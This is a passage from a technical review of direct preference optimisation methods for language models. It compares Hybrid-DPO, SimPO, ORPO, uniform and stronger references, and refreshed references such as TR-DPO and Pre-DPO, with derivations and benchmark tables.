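They therefore keep the reference where its margin is positive and ignore it elsewhere. The loss for a pair becomes

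−log σ(β × (policy margin − max{0, reference margin})).

They named this loss Hybrid-DPO and shorten it to HyPO, which is also the abbreviation of Song and colleagues' unrelated method. The table shows how the weight of a pair with a reference margin of −40 changes as the policy improves.

| Policy margin | DPO, β = 0.1 | DPO, β = 0.01 | Hybrid-DPO, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 (start) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
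| −18 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.86 |
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.12 |

Hybrid-DPO gives a pair with a negative reference margin nearly full weight at the start of training and reduces that weight only as the policy begins to rank the responses correctly. If the reference margin is zero or positive, the weight is the same as in DPO.

The change also shifts the optimum when people disagree. Suppose that 88% of people prefer C to A, as in the three-response example, and β = 1. With a uniform reference, DPO's optimal odds of C to A are 7.4 to 1. If the reference gives odds of 0.4 to 1, the optimal odds are about 3 to 1 for DPO and 6.8 to 1 for Hybrid-DPO. If the reference gives odds of 2.5 to 1, they are 18.5 to 1 for DPO and 17.1 to 1 for Hybrid-DPO. So Hybrid-DPO acts almost like DPO with a uniform reference when the reference favours the less popular response, and almost like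 ordinary DPO when it favours the more popular one. The closed-form optimum from RLHF no longer applies, because the Hybrid-DPO loss uses different margins for the two orderings of the same pair.

The cleanest test compared DPO and Hybrid-DPO under identical settings, starting from the same SFT model, a Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. On held-out pairs, policy accuracy was 55.9% with DPO and 60.4% with Hybrid-DPO. GPT-4 preferred the Hybrid-DPO model's answers to the DPO model's 55.9% of the time. Training took about seven hours with either loss.

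The paper's main result is an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO on two benchmarks, across Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B models. This gain comes from clipping the margin, replacing the SFT reference with a SimPO-trained model, and adding a constant of 10 to the margin that the policy has to exceed. In the ablation on Llama 3, the full method beat DPO by 8.9 points on average, and removing the last two changes lowered its score by 4.2 points. Clipping the margin therefore accounts for about half of the gain in that experiment.

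The researchers acknowledge that clipping has a risk. If a label is wrong and the reference correctly favours the rejected response, DPO reduces the label's influence, while Hybrid-DPO trains on it at high weight. A negative margin may also reflect length rather than a misjudgement of quality, and ignoring it then puts more pressure on the model to produce long answers. One of the four main comparisons fits this concern. For the instruction-tuned Mistral model, Hybrid-DPO's raw AlpacaEval 2 win rate was 16.5 points higher than DPO's, but its length-corrected win rate was only 3.8 points higher. The other three comparisons do not show such a difference.

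### Pairs sampled from the model itself

Both UltraFeedback studies trained on responses from other models. In *Earlier Tokens Contribute More*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) plotted the reference margins of the original UltraFeedback pairs beside those of pairs regenerated by the model being trained. The margins of the regenerated pairs were closer to zero on average and varied less.

Two samples from the same model at the same settings are both typical of it, so neither has a systematic advantage in probability. A response from another model may have a style or length that is unlikely under the reference, and that difference affects the margin whether or not people care about it.

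Shao and colleagues argue that the reference matters little on such pairs and that developers can leave it out. They tested this with a variant of DPO that gives later tokens less influence by multiplying the log-ratio of the token at position t by γ^t, with γ slightly below 1. They started from three publicly available instruction-tuned models. For the self-sampled data, they drew five responses to each prompt and used a reward model to pick the best and the worst. The table gives length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 scores.

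| | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Mistral NeMo 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 40.1 | 47.2 | 47.7 |
| DPO on other models' responses | 40.3 | 48.8 | 49.3 |
| DPO on the model's own responses | 47.6 | 53.4 | 53.3 |
| Decay loss with reference, own responses | 53.5 | 59.7 | 62.1 |
| Decay loss without reference, own responses | 53.9 | 60.8 | 62.4 |

Removing the reference from the decay loss changed the scores by about a point at most, which supports the argument, but this is weaker evidence about ordinary DPO. At γ = 0.98, the best value in the experiments, the token weights in a response sum to at most 50, so the decay already shrinks the reference margins of long responses. DPO's gain from self-sampled data could also come from the source of the pairs or from their judge, since both changed.

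Removing the reference from the DPO loss changes the loss by at most β times the size of the reference margin. For two self-sampled responses with a reference margin of 30, the change is at most 3 at β = 0.1 and 0.3 at β = 0.01. Leaving out the reference is therefore safest with self-sampled pairs and a small β.

The SFT model has the best theoretical justification as the reference when it produced the data, but that is also when the reference has the least effect on the loss. The SFT model still influences the result, because training starts from it and the comparisons include only responses it tends to give. When the responses come from other models, the reference affects the loss more but is less justified. It may still be useful for keeping the trained model close to the SFT model. On the original UltraFeedback pairs, SimPO, which uses no reference, reduced the Llama 3 model's score from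 40.1 to 0.8, while DPO left it almost unchanged. SimPO scored higher than DPO on the other two models, so this restraint is not always necessary.

### What recent open models use

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes a family of open models trained in three stages: SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The DPO stage uses the SFT model it starts from as the reference, with β set to 5. *WildTrace* (2026) repeated the DPO stage for the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model with the same β.

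A β of 5 looks very different from the 0.01 to 0.1 in Liu and colleagues' experiments, but the scale is different. The Olmo developers use a length-normalised loss, in which the implicit reward of a response is

(β/|y|) × log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)),

where |y| is the number of tokens in the response. For a pair of 500-token responses, β = 5 has the same effect as 0.01 in the ordinary loss. For 50-token responses, it is equivalent to 0.1. If the two responses have different lengths, no single ordinary β is equivalent, because the same change in implicit reward requires a larger change in the total log-probability of the longer response.

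*Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer* uses the same setup as Olmo 3, with β = 5, to train the SFT version of the earlier OLMo 2. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025), a study of how well models stick to given facts, also uses the SFT model as its fixed reference, with the same β and the same length-normalised loss. *GAW-PO* (2026) starts from Olmo 3's SFT model but uses β = 0.1 for its own loss, which weights tokens individually.

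The original recipe samples the preference data from the SFT model, but developers can take the data from elsewhere and still keep the SFT model as the reference, where it serves as a starting point and a restraint. For Olmo 3 Think, the version of Olmo 3 that reasons at length before answering, further SFT on responses from Qwen3 32B, another open model, made performance worse. The developers then used those responses as the chosen ones in preference pairs, with worse responses as the rejected ones. DPO on these pairs raised the 32-billion-parameter model's score on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition from 66.2 to 70.7 and on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, from 75.8 to 81.9. Its score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, fell from 83.9 to 80.6.

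The idea behind these pairs comes from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), which holds that the gap in quality between the two responses matters more than the quality of either one. The paper reports that when an SFT model with 8 billion parameters was tuned on 21 datasets with different gaps, larger gaps generally led to larger gains. The trend did not hold when the chosen responses came from a model much weaker than the SFT model. The paper also suggests that training may do harm when both responses are much better than the SFT model's own, because it lowers the probability of a rejected response that the model would do well to imitate. Even with this approach, then, results depend on how the data compare with the reference model.

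DPO does not always follow SFT directly. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists the training stages of Apertus 1.5, another open model, as SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO and a final alignment stage. *Ministral 3* (2026) also applies DPO after reinforcement learning to its reasoning models, in an online form in which a reward model scores the model's own responses. If both projects use the usual default reference, a frozen copy of the policy at the start of DPO, their reference is a model that reinforcement learning has already changed, not the SFT model.

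## The uniform reference and losses that need no reference model

Dropping the reference policy removes a second model from memory and a second forward pass from each training step. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the memory saving at 70 to 140 GB for a model with 70 billion parameters, which is the size of the weights at one or two bytes each. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, measured smaller savings on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, about 10% of peak memory and 20% of run time. A frozen reference uses less memory than the trained policy, which also needs room for gradients, optimiser statistics and stored activations. The run-time saving is close to what one would expect, since a backward pass takes roughly twice as much compute as a forward pass, which makes the reference's forward pass about a quarter of the work in DPO.

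The extra computation is a weak reason to drop the reference when the dataset is fixed, because developers can run the reference in advance, although Meng and colleagues note that this is not standard practice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* adds that DPO's reference becomes less relevant as the policy moves away from it, but warns that a model trained without a reference can collapse or drift more easily.

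### Reward plus entropy

Without a reference, the DPO loss becomes the uniform loss from CPO, with no likelihood term. Liu and colleagues prove that minimising this loss solves a different problem from the one DPO solves:

maximise E[r(x,y)] + β H(π_θ(·|x)).

Here H is the entropy, the average of −log π_θ(y|x) over the policy's own responses. It is larger when the policy spreads its probability over more responses. If there are N possible responses and the reference gives each a probability of 1/N, the KL divergence from the reference is log N − H. The KL penalty therefore subtracts β(log N − H), which is the same as adding βH apart from the constant β log N.

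The proof by Liu and colleagues follows DPO's derivation with entropy in place of the KL penalty. The optimum is exp(r(x,y)/β)/Z(x), which is DPO's formula without π_ref. They also prove that every reward function has an equivalent implicit reward of the form β log π(y|x). A reference-free loss can therefore fit any Bradley–Terry preferences that DPO can fit, but it lacks information about responses that nobody compared.

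This matters little in the three-response example, because all three responses are sensible, but it matters for real text, where most possible responses are gibberish. Suppose every response has 200 tokens, the vocabulary has 32,000, and a fluent writer has about three sensible choices for each token. Possible responses then outnumber fluent ones by a factor of (32,000/3)^200, or about e^1855. For the optimal policy under the uniform reference to write mostly fluent text, the reward of fluent text must exceed that of gibberish by more than 1,855β, which is about 186 points at β = 0.1. Reward scores usually span a far smaller range. An SFT reference gives gibberish almost no probability, so a modest difference in reward is enough.

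Training on a fixed dataset does not reach this optimum, because it starts from a fluent model, stops early, and uses pairs in which both responses are usually fluent. The objective itself does not prevent the model from moving toward it.

### Uniform over responses or over tokens

The reference cancels from the loss only if it gives both responses the same probability whatever their lengths. No distribution can do this for text of unlimited length, because infinitely many equal probabilities cannot add up to 1. If there is a maximum length, such a distribution exists but is a strange model of text. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, only about one possible string in 32,000 is shorter than the maximum, so samples from this distribution would almost always be of maximum length.

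A model that picks every token at random is a more natural candidate. If the vocabulary has V tokens, this model gives a response of n tokens the probability 1/V^n, and the reference no longer cancels. In the DPO loss, it adds

β × (|y_w| − |y_l|) × log V

to the chosen response's lead in implicit reward, where |y| is the number of tokens. With V = 32,000, β = 0.1 and a chosen response 10 tokens longer than the rejected one, the term is about 10.4. The loss on that pair is then close to zero before training begins.

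The table shows how strongly a pair's starting weight depends on length under each kind of reference. It assumes β = 0.1 and a starting model that gives tokens an average log-probability of −1 in both responses.

| Reference | Chosen 50 tokens longer | Chosen 10 tokens longer | Chosen 10 tokens shorter | Chosen 50 tokens shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model (the starting model) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
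| Uniform over responses | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| Uniform over tokens | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A reference uniform over tokens favours short responses, because training ignores pairs in which people chose the longer response and learns from those in which they chose the shorter one. In RLHF terms, this reference lowers the reward by β log V, about one point, for every token the policy writes, though the entropy bonus offsets part of this. A reference uniform over responses favours long ones. Longer responses have lower log-probabilities, so pairs with a longer chosen response look badly ranked and get the most weight.

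### SimPO

SimPO (simple preference optimization) avoids both biases by averaging log-probabilities over tokens. Its loss for a pair is

−log σ((β/|y_w|) log π_θ(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π_θ(y_l|x) − γ),

where γ is a fixed target margin by which the chosen response's score should exceed the rejected one's. The settings that Meng and colleagues used for four models had β between 2 and 2.5 and γ between 0.3 and 1.6. For 200-token responses, β = 2 corresponds to 0.01 in the ordinary loss. If the two responses have the same average log-probability, the pair starts with a weight of σ(γ), whatever their lengths. At γ = 1.6 this is 0.83, and it falls to one half only when the chosen response's tokens are on average about 2.2 times as probable as the rejected one's.

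The main argument for SimPO is that it trains the average log-probability per token, the quantity that matters when the model generates text. Meng and colleagues found that in almost half of the training pairs that DPO's implicit reward ranked correctly, the trained policy still gave the rejected response the higher average. SimPO's score is this average multiplied by β, so the two always rank responses the same way.

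Meng and colleagues removed parts of the loss one at a time to see which ones matter. The table gives length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 scores for a Mistral 7B model they had fine-tuned themselves and for the publicly released instruction-tuned version.

| | Mistral 7B, own SFT | Mistral 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 |
| SimPO without the margin (γ = 0) | 16.8 | 30.9 |
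| SimPO without length normalisation | 11.9 | 19.1 |

Without length normalisation, SimPO performed worse than DPO on both models and led to long, repetitive text. The correlation between a response's length and its average log-probability was 0.82 without normalisation, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO. DPO's reference thus corrects part of the length bias, because a long response has a low probability under both the policy and the reference, and taking their ratio cancels much of the effect.

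In SimPO, a larger target margin γ keeps the weight of each pair high for longer and so pushes the policy further. When Meng and colleagues raised γ in their experiments, the likelihood of the chosen responses fell, and the AlpacaEval score first rose and then fell. It is therefore questionable to call the margin SimPO's regulariser, the part that keeps training in check, as the theoretical overview *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) does. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) gives a more balanced account, in which SimPO relies on β and γ together to limit drift.

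Meng and colleagues credit a small learning rate, varied preference data and the model's resistance to forgetting with keeping the SimPO-trained model close to its starting point. They found that the KL divergence from the starting model was reasonably small on held-out chosen responses. They still warn that SimPO could in principle reach a low loss while the model degenerates.

### Is SimPO the same as DPO with a uniform reference?

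Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaDPO*, state as a theorem that SimPO is a special case of DPO in which the reference is uniform. Their argument replaces π_ref with a uniform distribution U in the DPO loss and defines

γ = β (log U(y_w|x) − log U(y_l|x)),

which they call a constant. They then apply length normalisation to the policy's terms and arrive at the SimPO loss.

The difficulty is the value of γ. If U gives the two responses equal probability, γ is zero. If U is uniform over tokens, γ depends on the lengths of the two responses and is negative when the chosen one is longer. Dividing this reference's log-probability by length, as SimPO does with the policy's, makes its term in the loss −β log V for every response, so the terms cancel. Length-normalised DPO with a reference uniform over tokens is therefore exactly SimPO with γ = 0. The theorem is correct for that version of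 SimPO, which scored 16.8 instead of 21.5 in the Mistral experiment.

No other fixed reference can produce a positive constant margin γ. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and A to C. A margin of γ on the first two pairs means the reference's log-probability falls by γ/β from A to B and again from B to C. The margin between A and C must then be 2γ, but SimPO uses γ for that pair too.

Wu and colleagues anticipate the objection that a uniform policy should not distinguish winners from losers. They reply that winners and losers have different selection probabilities because a reward model scores them. But this selection happens after sampling. The DPO formula contains the probability that the reference produces a response, which does not depend on the label the response later receives.

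A margin and a reference have different effects on what the model learns when people disagree. If 80% of people prefer one response, the loss without a margin is lowest when that response scores log 4 ≈ 1.39 higher. With γ = 1.6, the best gap is about 2.7. If people are evenly divided, the best gap is zero in both cases. A margin therefore exaggerates the majority's preference, whichever response that is, while a reference favours particular responses regardless of what people prefer.

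Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, describe γ more loosely as a fixed substitute for DPO's reference margin, which varies from pair to pair. When they trained Pythia 1B with DPO, the average reference margin stayed within a narrow range, which suggests to them that a constant could largely replace it. But they also report that the reference margin is typically small and negative, which makes a pair easier to satisfy, whereas SimPO's positive margin makes every pair harder to satisfy.

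### Entropy when the policy writes its own responses

Çağatan and Akgün derive SimPO from reward plus entropy and treat length normalisation and the margin as practical additions with no basis in the derivation. But averaging the entropy bonus over tokens recovers the normalisation almost exactly. Maximising the average of r(x,y) − (β/|y|) log π_θ(y|x) gives an implicit reward of (β/|y|)(log π_θ(y|x) + 1), up to a constant for each prompt. SimPO's score differs from this by β/|y|, which is 0.01 for a 200-token response at β = 2.

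Çağatan and Akgün also used this objective for online training, on the Reddit summarisation task with Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They ran the same reinforcement learning algorithm with either the usual KL penalty towards the SFT model or the entropy bonus. GPT-4o mini compared the resulting summaries with human-written ones.

At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, where the KL penalty worked well, every model with the entropy bonus overoptimised, meaning that its reward rose while its summaries got worse. At 10⁻⁷, the smallest model improved on its SFT starting point, but it did about as well without the bonus. The 2.8-billion-parameter model never beat its starting point with the bonus, even at 5 × 10⁻⁸, and limiting the size of each update more tightly did not help.

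Çağatan and Akgün's explanation is that the KL penalty pulls a drifting policy back, whereas the entropy bonus can reward the drift because it increases when the policy gives its own responses lower probability. To test this, they penalised entropy instead. The smallest model then trained stably at 10⁻⁶, but no setting produced stable improvement in the 2.8-billion-parameter model. Entropy therefore accounts for only part of the problem.

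They ran each configuration once, on a single task, so some of the differences between model sizes may be noise. Noise is a harder explanation to accept for the 2.8-billion-parameter model, which collapsed at every entropy setting they tried. The collapse also fits the earlier calculation about gibberish, since an online policy can start producing text that no preference pair contains.

### ORPO

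SimPO relies on its starting model, but ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) also includes an anchor in the loss. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, designed it to replace both SFT and preference training with a single stage that starts from a pretrained model. Let p(y|x) = exp((1/|y|) log π_θ(y|x)), the geometric mean of the probabilities of a response's tokens. The odds of a response are p/(1 − p), and the loss for a pair is

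−log p(y_w|x) − λ log σ(log odds(y_w|x) − log odds(y_l|x)).

The left-hand term is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the chosen response, averaged over tokens. The other term, weighted by λ, penalises the model when the rejected response's odds are similar to or higher than the chosen response's. *RainbowPO* (2024) compares ORPO with CPO, which uses probabilities instead of odds and does not normalise for length.

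Hong and colleagues motivate the penalty with an experiment on OPT-350M, a small language model. They fine-tuned it only on the chosen responses from Anthropic's dialogue data and tracked the log-probabilities of both responses in each pair. The log-probabilities of the rejected responses rose along with those of the chosen ones and sometimes exceeded them, so the model had learned to write dialogue but not which responses people prefer.

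The penalty is small in practice. Suppose the chosen response has p = 0.40 and the rejected one 0.35, with λ = 0.1, the value Hong and colleagues used for Mistral 7B. The odds are 0.67 and 0.54, so the preference term contributes about 0.06 to a total loss of 0.98. A training step raises the average log-probability of the chosen response with weight 1.07 and lowers that of the rejected one with weight 0.07. ORPO is therefore mostly supervised fine-tuning with a slight push away from the rejected response, and the likelihood term keeps the model close to the distribution of chosen responses.

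*DPL* (Nath, Volozin and colleagues, 2025) argues that ORPO and SimPO both assume a uniform reference, and that ORPO's factor 1 − p and SimPO's length normalisation act as surrogates for the KL penalty. It shows that these surrogates are weak. If everyone prefers y_w to y_l, the preference loss is lowest when the probability of y_l falls to zero, and no finite β prevents this. The same is true of DPO when each pair has only one label, so the argument is not specific to losses without a reference. In CPO and the full ORPO loss, a likelihood term keeps the chosen response from becoming improbable.

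The original evidence for ORPO comes from comparisons with weak baselines. On AlpacaEval 2 without length correction, Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters) won 6.35% of comparisons after ORPO and 0.78% after SFT and DPO. Llama 2 7B won 9.44% with ORPO, while SFT and DPO produced a model whose outputs Hong and colleagues could not evaluate. These results suggest that the DPO runs failed. Mistral 7B won 11.33% with ORPO, compared with 10.99% for Zephyr, which its developers trained from the same base model with DPO. Each figure has a standard error of about one point.

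### DPO against reference-free losses

Liu and colleagues made the most controlled comparison, changing only the reference in the DPO loss while keeping the same Mistral 7B SFT model and preference data. They removed the reference in one variant and replaced it in another with p(y), the SFT model's probability of the response without the prompt. This probability is still higher for fluent text but does not depend on the prompt. By Bayes' theorem, the ratio of π_θ(y|x) to p(y) measures how well the response predicts the prompt. The table gives the best result for each loss over several values of β.

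| | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | Mean answer length | Policy accuracy on held-out pairs | Best β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 7.57 | 205 | 43.5% | |
| DPO with SFT reference | 16.25 | 359 | 60.5% | 0.01 |
| No reference | 12.84 | 745 | 69.7% | 100 |
| Language model without the prompt as reference | 13.63 | 389 | 60.2% | 0.01 |

DPO scored highest. The model trained without a reference scored 3.4 points lower, and its answers were twice as long. On 804 prompts, that gap in score is about twice its standard error, so the ranking is likely but not certain. The difference in length is much clearer. The reference without the prompt kept answers almost as short as DPO's reference did, which suggests that a general model of fluent text is enough to prevent much of the increase in length.

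The best β without a reference was 10,000 times DPO's. Liu and colleagues suggest that higher entropy helps to prevent degeneration. The weight each pair gets in training offers another explanation. At β = 100, a pair has almost no weight once the chosen response's log-probability exceeds the rejected one's by 0.05, so training corrects wrongly ranked pairs and then has little further effect on them. This fits the model's high policy accuracy. The SFT model tends to misrank pairs whose chosen response is longer, so correcting them may also have taught the model to write at length.

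Liu and colleagues took ORPO's score of 14.7 from the AlpacaEval leaderboard, for a model trained in a comparable way, rather than training one themselves. ORPO had looked better than DPO because its developers compared it with Zephyr, a DPO model trained with β = 0.1 that scored 13.42. With β = 0.01, DPO scores higher than ORPO, although neither gap is much larger than the noise.

Meng and colleagues found that SimPO beat DPO in all four settings they tested. The length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 scores are below. The first two models are SFT models they trained themselves, and the preference pairs for these came from UltraFeedback. For the instruction-tuned models, they sampled new pairs from the models and ranked them with a reward model.

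| | Mistral 7B, own SFT | Llama 3 8B, own SFT | Mistral 7B Instruct | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.4 | 6.2 | 17.1 | 26.0 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 18.2 | 26.8 | 40.3 |
| ORPO | 14.7 | 12.2 | 24.5 | 28.5 |
| CPO | 9.8 | 10.8 | 23.8 | 28.9 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 22.0 | 32.1 | 44.7 |

Poor tuning of β explains why ORPO once looked better than DPO, but not why SimPO did. Meng and colleagues tried β = 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 for DPO, including the best value that Liu and colleagues found for Mistral. Their DPO score was 15.1, close to the 16.25 in the other study, while SimPO scored 21.5. However, their search ranges allowed 48 combinations of settings for SimPO and only 12 for DPO, which may have favoured SimPO somewhat.

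The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they tested different losses. Liu and colleagues' reference-free loss has neither length normalisation nor a margin. When Meng and colleagues removed only the normalisation, SimPO scored 11.9, close to the 12.84 in Liu and colleagues' study and below DPO. With normalisation but no margin, it scored 16.8, about the same as well-tuned DPO. On this model, then, normalisation compensates for the missing reference, and the margin accounts for SimPO's lead.

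Later comparisons favour SimPO on chat benchmarks. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) reports length-corrected scores of 54.3 for SimPO and 46.8 for DPO on Llama 3 8B Instruct, and 29.3 and 22.5 on Mistral 7B Instruct. SimPO's lead on Llama 3 is 7.5 points on this score, but only 3.4 when averaged over the three win rates the paper reports. Giving DPO a target margin that varies from pair to pair raised its length-corrected score by only about one point, so a margin does not reliably close the gap.

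The advantage disappears on broader tests. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* compared SimPO with DPO on Tülu 3, an 8-billion-parameter SFT model, using the same preference data for both and trying eight combinations of settings for SimPO. SimPO raised the average score on eleven benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, coding and instruction following by 5.2 points, about one point less than DPO. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) compared DPO variants on the Open LLM Leaderboard, another collection of knowledge and reasoning tests. ORPO had the best average on the base versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, but no method was best everywhere.

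ORPO's likelihood term may explain its strength on such tests. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of the Mistral model that Meng and colleagues fine-tuned fell from 28.1% to 21.8% with DPO and 22.2% with SimPO, but rose to 42.2% with ORPO. With Mistral 7B Instruct, however, ORPO lowered accuracy from 40.5% to 36.9%. In *Edit Once, Update Everywhere* (2025), a study of editing facts in a model across languages, ORPO did best and DPO made the fine-tuned model worse, which the paper attributes to DPO's lack of a likelihood term. But in *Chain of Strategy Optimization Makes Large Language Models Better Emotional Supporter* (2025), which trained dialogue models on preference pairs for emotional support, DPO, SimPO and ORPO all worked, and some alternatives outperformed DPO.

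## Stronger, updated and combined references

Some researchers have kept a reference policy but looked for a better one than the SFT model. They have used a stronger model, updated the reference during training, combined several models, or changed how the reference margin enters the loss.

All of these changes affect the guarantee that comes with the KL penalty. For a single fixed reference and rewards of at most R′ in absolute value, Song and colleagues bound the optimal policy's KL divergence from the reference at 2R′/β. This bound is already a weak safeguard against rare bad behaviour, and most of the alternatives either loosen it or limit divergence from a different distribution instead.

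### A stronger model

Liu and colleagues trained the Mistral 7B and Tulu 2 models from their β experiments against each of two stronger references, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct. The table gives length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 scores at the best β for each combination.

| Reference | Reference's own score | Mistral 7B | Best β | Tulu 2 7B | Best β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The SFT model itself | 7.57 (Mistral), 8.50 (Tulu 2) | 16.25 | 0.01 | 10.46 | 0.02 |
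| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 20.55 | 20.25 | 1 | 7.85 | 1 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 34.40 | 15.37 | 0.01 | 11.17 | 1 |

Only one of the four new combinations gave a clear gain. Mistral 7B improved by 4 points with the Mistral reference, about twice the standard error of the difference. Tulu 2's gain of 0.7 points with the Llama 3 reference could easily be noise. With the Mistral reference, Tulu 2 scored lower after training than before, and it degenerated at every β of 0.1 or less.

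Liu and colleagues suggest that a reference has to resemble the model in training. Their Mistral 7B and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 come from the same base model, while Tulu 2 comes from Llama 2, a predecessor of Llama 3. The reference and the model in training can have different tokenizers, as Tulu 2 and Llama 3 do, because the DPO loss only needs the probability of a whole response. Nobody has a good way to measure the resemblance in advance. Liu and colleagues point out that estimates of the KL divergence between the two models, an obvious measure, have high variance because there are so many possible responses.

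The best score, 20.25, is slightly below the reference's own 20.55, so the model may have learned to imitate the reference rather than to satisfy the preferences. The best β also rose from 0.01 to 1 with the stronger reference, which supports this interpretation because a large β keeps the optimal policy close to the reference. In the three-response example with β = 10, the optimum is about (0.46, 0.31, 0.23), close to the reference's (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Mistral 7B still scored 18.74 at β = 10, so it kept most of its improvement even with an optimum that nearly matches the reference.

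Each pair's weight in a training step is σ(β × (reference margin − policy margin)). At β = 10, the weight is 0.99 when the policy margin is 0.5 below the reference's and 0.01 when it is 0.5 above. Training therefore raises the policy margin to around the reference's level and then has little further effect. The loss never lowers a margin that is already higher than the reference's. The labels determine which response counts as chosen, while the reference determines how much weight each pair gets and how far its margin rises.

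Liu and colleagues did not train the same model directly on the reference's own answers, which would have shown how much the preference labels add. They also tried a reference that could not bring in outside knowledge, the Mistral 7B model they had already trained with DPO at β = 0.01. A new run from the SFT model with this reference scored 16.75 at β = 1, compared with 16.24 for the reference itself. The half-point gain is well within the noise, though they count it as further evidence for stronger references.

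A stronger reference of the same size as the trained model has limited use, since a developer who has it could deploy it directly. A much larger reference would be more useful, but Llama-3-70B-Instruct did not clearly help either model. The KL penalty also measures distance from the stronger model, so it no longer keeps the policy close to the SFT model. DPO evaluates the reference only on the responses in the dataset, so a policy that starts far from the reference may stay far from it on other responses.

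### Refreshing the reference during training

Gorbatovski and colleagues proposed trust-region DPO (TR-DPO) in 2024. It needs no outside model, because the reference follows the policy. Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, describe its two kinds of update. A soft update moves the reference's parameters part of the way towards the policy's,

θ_ref ← αθ + (1 − α)θ_ref, with α between 0 and 1,

and a hard update copies the policy into the reference at regular intervals.

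A hard update, which copies the policy into the reference, restores the weight of pairs that DPO has stopped learning from. In the earlier example of a pair with a reference margin of −40 at β = 0.1, the weight has fallen to 0.1 by the time the policy margin reaches −18. A hard update at that point resets the weight to 0.5. By the time the weight falls to 0.1 again, the policy margin is about 4, so the policy ranks the pair correctly. Hard updates also restore the weight of mislabelled pairs.

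If the reference followed the policy at every step, every pair would have a weight of 0.5, which amounts to the unweighted training that Rafailov and colleagues found can make a model degenerate. In *Pre-DPO*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that frequent updates weaken the reference's restraint on the policy and make the weights more uniform. Update frequency is therefore a setting to tune, like β.

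Updating the reference keeps the policy near its recent versions, but its distance from the SFT model can keep growing. If training reached the optimum before each of n − 1 hard updates of the reference and again at the end, the final policy would be proportional to π_SFT exp(nr/β), and the upper bound on its KL divergence from the SFT model would be 2nR′/β.

### Training once and starting again

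Pre-DPO uses the outcome of one training run to guide another. The procedure has three steps:

- Train the SFT model on the preference data with DPO or SimPO.
- Freeze the result and make it the reference, which Pan and colleagues call the guiding reference model.
- Go back to the original SFT model and train it with DPO on the same data against the new reference.

The restart changes the starting weights, which are all 0.5 in ordinary DPO. In the second run of Pre-DPO, a pair's starting weight is σ(β × (guide's margin − SFT margin)). At β = 0.05, a pair whose margin rose by 20 in the first run starts at 0.73, and one whose margin fell by 20 starts at 0.27. Pan and colleagues see this as a way to concentrate training on pairs the model can learn. Some of the pairs with low weights will have wrong labels, but others may just be difficult.

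They tested Pre-DPO on two model families, using both base models that they first fine-tuned themselves and the released instruction-tuned versions. For the instruction-tuned models, they sampled new preference pairs from the model itself. The table gives length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 scores.

| | Llama 3.2 3B, own SFT | Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | Qwen2.5 7B, own SFT | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
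| Starting model | 6.1 | 19.0 | 18.6 | 31.2 |
| DPO | 10.5 | 36.3 | 24.8 | 52.2 |
| Pre-DPO, guided by that DPO model | 12.5 | 39.3 | 27.4 | 53.3 |
| SimPO | 13.1 | 33.8 | 34.7 | 51.7 |
| Pre-DPO, guided by that SimPO model | 18.1 | 35.0 | 37.2 | 54.6 |

Pre-DPO beat its guiding reference in all eight comparisons, by 2.5 points on average, so it did more than imitate that reference. On Arena-Hard, a second benchmark with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, it scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons and half a point lower in the other. Its answers were not much longer on average.

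Pre-DPO takes about twice as much training as DPO, so Pan and colleagues also trained the two Llama models with ordinary DPO for two passes through the data. These models scored 11.0 and 35.2, compared with 12.5 and 39.3 for Pre-DPO, so extra training alone does not explain the gain.

The closed-form optimum does not explain the improvement either. If both runs reached their optima, with penalty weights β₁ and β₂, the final policy would be proportional to π_SFT exp(r/β₁ + r/β₂), the same as one run with a smaller β. For the fine-tuned Qwen model, the best β was 0.005 for DPO and 0.2 for Pre-DPO, which together are equivalent to a single run at about 0.0049. Such a small change in β should make no visible difference, yet the score rose by 2.6 points. The improvement must come from the path of training, which the pair weights control.

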